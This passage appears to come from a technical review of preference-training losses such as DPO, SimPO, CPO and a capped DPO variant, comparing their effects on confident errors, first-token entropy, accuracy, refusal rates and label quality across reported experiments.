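Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length don't explain the rise. Tülu 3's preference stage used length-normalised DPO, which did not prevent the rise. But each stage also introduced new training data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the loss.

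To compare the losses directly, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with each one for one epoch on 3,000 pairs. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of errors that were confident | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 1,615 | 13.9% | 0.91 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 13.9% | 0.80 |
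| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 13.9% | 0.99 |
| DPO with a ceiling | 47.7% | 1,580 | 13.6% | 0.88 |

SimPO produced the largest number of confident errors, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the missing reference model. But the number was higher because SimPO made more errors of every kind, and the share that were confident did not change. Its first-token entropy also rose, whereas the derivation predicts a collapse.

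The drop in accuracy is concerning, but it comes from a single run whose learning rate may have been unsuitable. Huang and colleagues give a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for their DPO runs and say they trained with every loss in this comparison under identical conditions. That would be ten times the rate Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, and they had found that high rates cause forgetting.

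The DPO experiments give some support to the idea that a reference model helps. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, which ties the model more closely to its reference, reduced confident errors from 1,701 to 1,595. SimPO has no reference model, but it also differs from DPO in its length normalisation and target margin, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

The last row of the table is Huang and colleagues' own remedy, which caps the reward gap:

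$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\;M_{\max})\big),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\log|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's first-token entropy, $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary, and $\gamma$ here sets how much uncertainty lowers the ceiling. The capped loss stops widening the gap once it is too large, unlike SimPO's target margin, which pushes hard to widen the gap until it is large enough.

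In a longer run with Mistral, the cap reduced confident errors by 2.4% after one epoch and by 35.3% after eight. By then DPO's accuracy had fallen to 43.8%, while the capped version was still at 47.6%. The cap therefore mainly protects against overtraining and helps little in the single epoch that preference training usually lasts. The adjustment for uncertainty matters less than the cap. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, DPO made 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed cap and 138 for an adjustable one with the default settings.

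### Refusals and harmful requests

The chat scores don't show whether a fix makes a model safer. Meng and colleagues point out that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty, and that UltraFeedback mostly teaches helpfulness. They see some promise in the results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. SimPO improved all four models by 2 to 14 points, while DPO improved three of the four. But a model can avoid misconceptions without knowing more facts, and SimPO lost accuracy in Huang and colleagues' test of factual knowledge. Neither test measures how a model responds to a dangerous request.

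In a more direct test of refusals, Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term kept DPO from lowering the refusal rate. This result may not apply to CPO or SimPO, which also drop the reference model. The test used only unsafe requests, so it could not detect over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless ones. A likelihood term on refusals could plausibly make over-refusal worse, because it rewards the model for refusing on every training pair, no matter how well the model already ranks the two answers.

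### Conditions for transfer

Label quality often matters more than the loss. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose by 9.0 points for SimPO, 7.9 for DPO and 5.2 for CPO. Each gain was larger than SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO with the old labels. The relabelled data also brought the best losses closer together on Arena-Hard, where DPO scored 35.2%, SimPO 36.5% and IPO 36.6%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less with a strong starting model and good data.

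**The quality of the preferred answer** matters most for losses with a likelihood term, since that term teaches the model to copy the answer. Professional corrections and good translations are worth copying. But many preferred answers in UltraFeedback come from models stronger than Mistral-Base, and CPO still did worse than DPO there. Copying a good answer probably helps more when the task allows few alternatives, as translation does, than when thousands of answers would be equally good.

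Who wrote the answers does not predict how CPO compares with DPO. In the two Instruct setups, the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair. CPO trailed DPO by 3.0 points in one of them, the smallest gap in any setup, and by 11.4 points in the other, the largest.

If displacement is the problem, a likelihood term should help more when the two answers are similar. The corrected translations offer some support for this. Editors changed the Russian texts much less than the German ones, and the likelihood term still helped after fine-tuning only for Russian. But two language pairs are limited evidence, and the texts also came from different subjects and translation systems.

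Length bias in the preference data is the best predictor of whether length normalisation will help. The main evidence is that length normalisation helped DPO on Mistral-Base, whose data have a strong length bias, but not on Mistral-Instruct. However, the two setups also differ in their starting model and the source of their answers. A cleaner test would keep the model and prompts fixed and select pairs with different length gaps from the same pool of answers.
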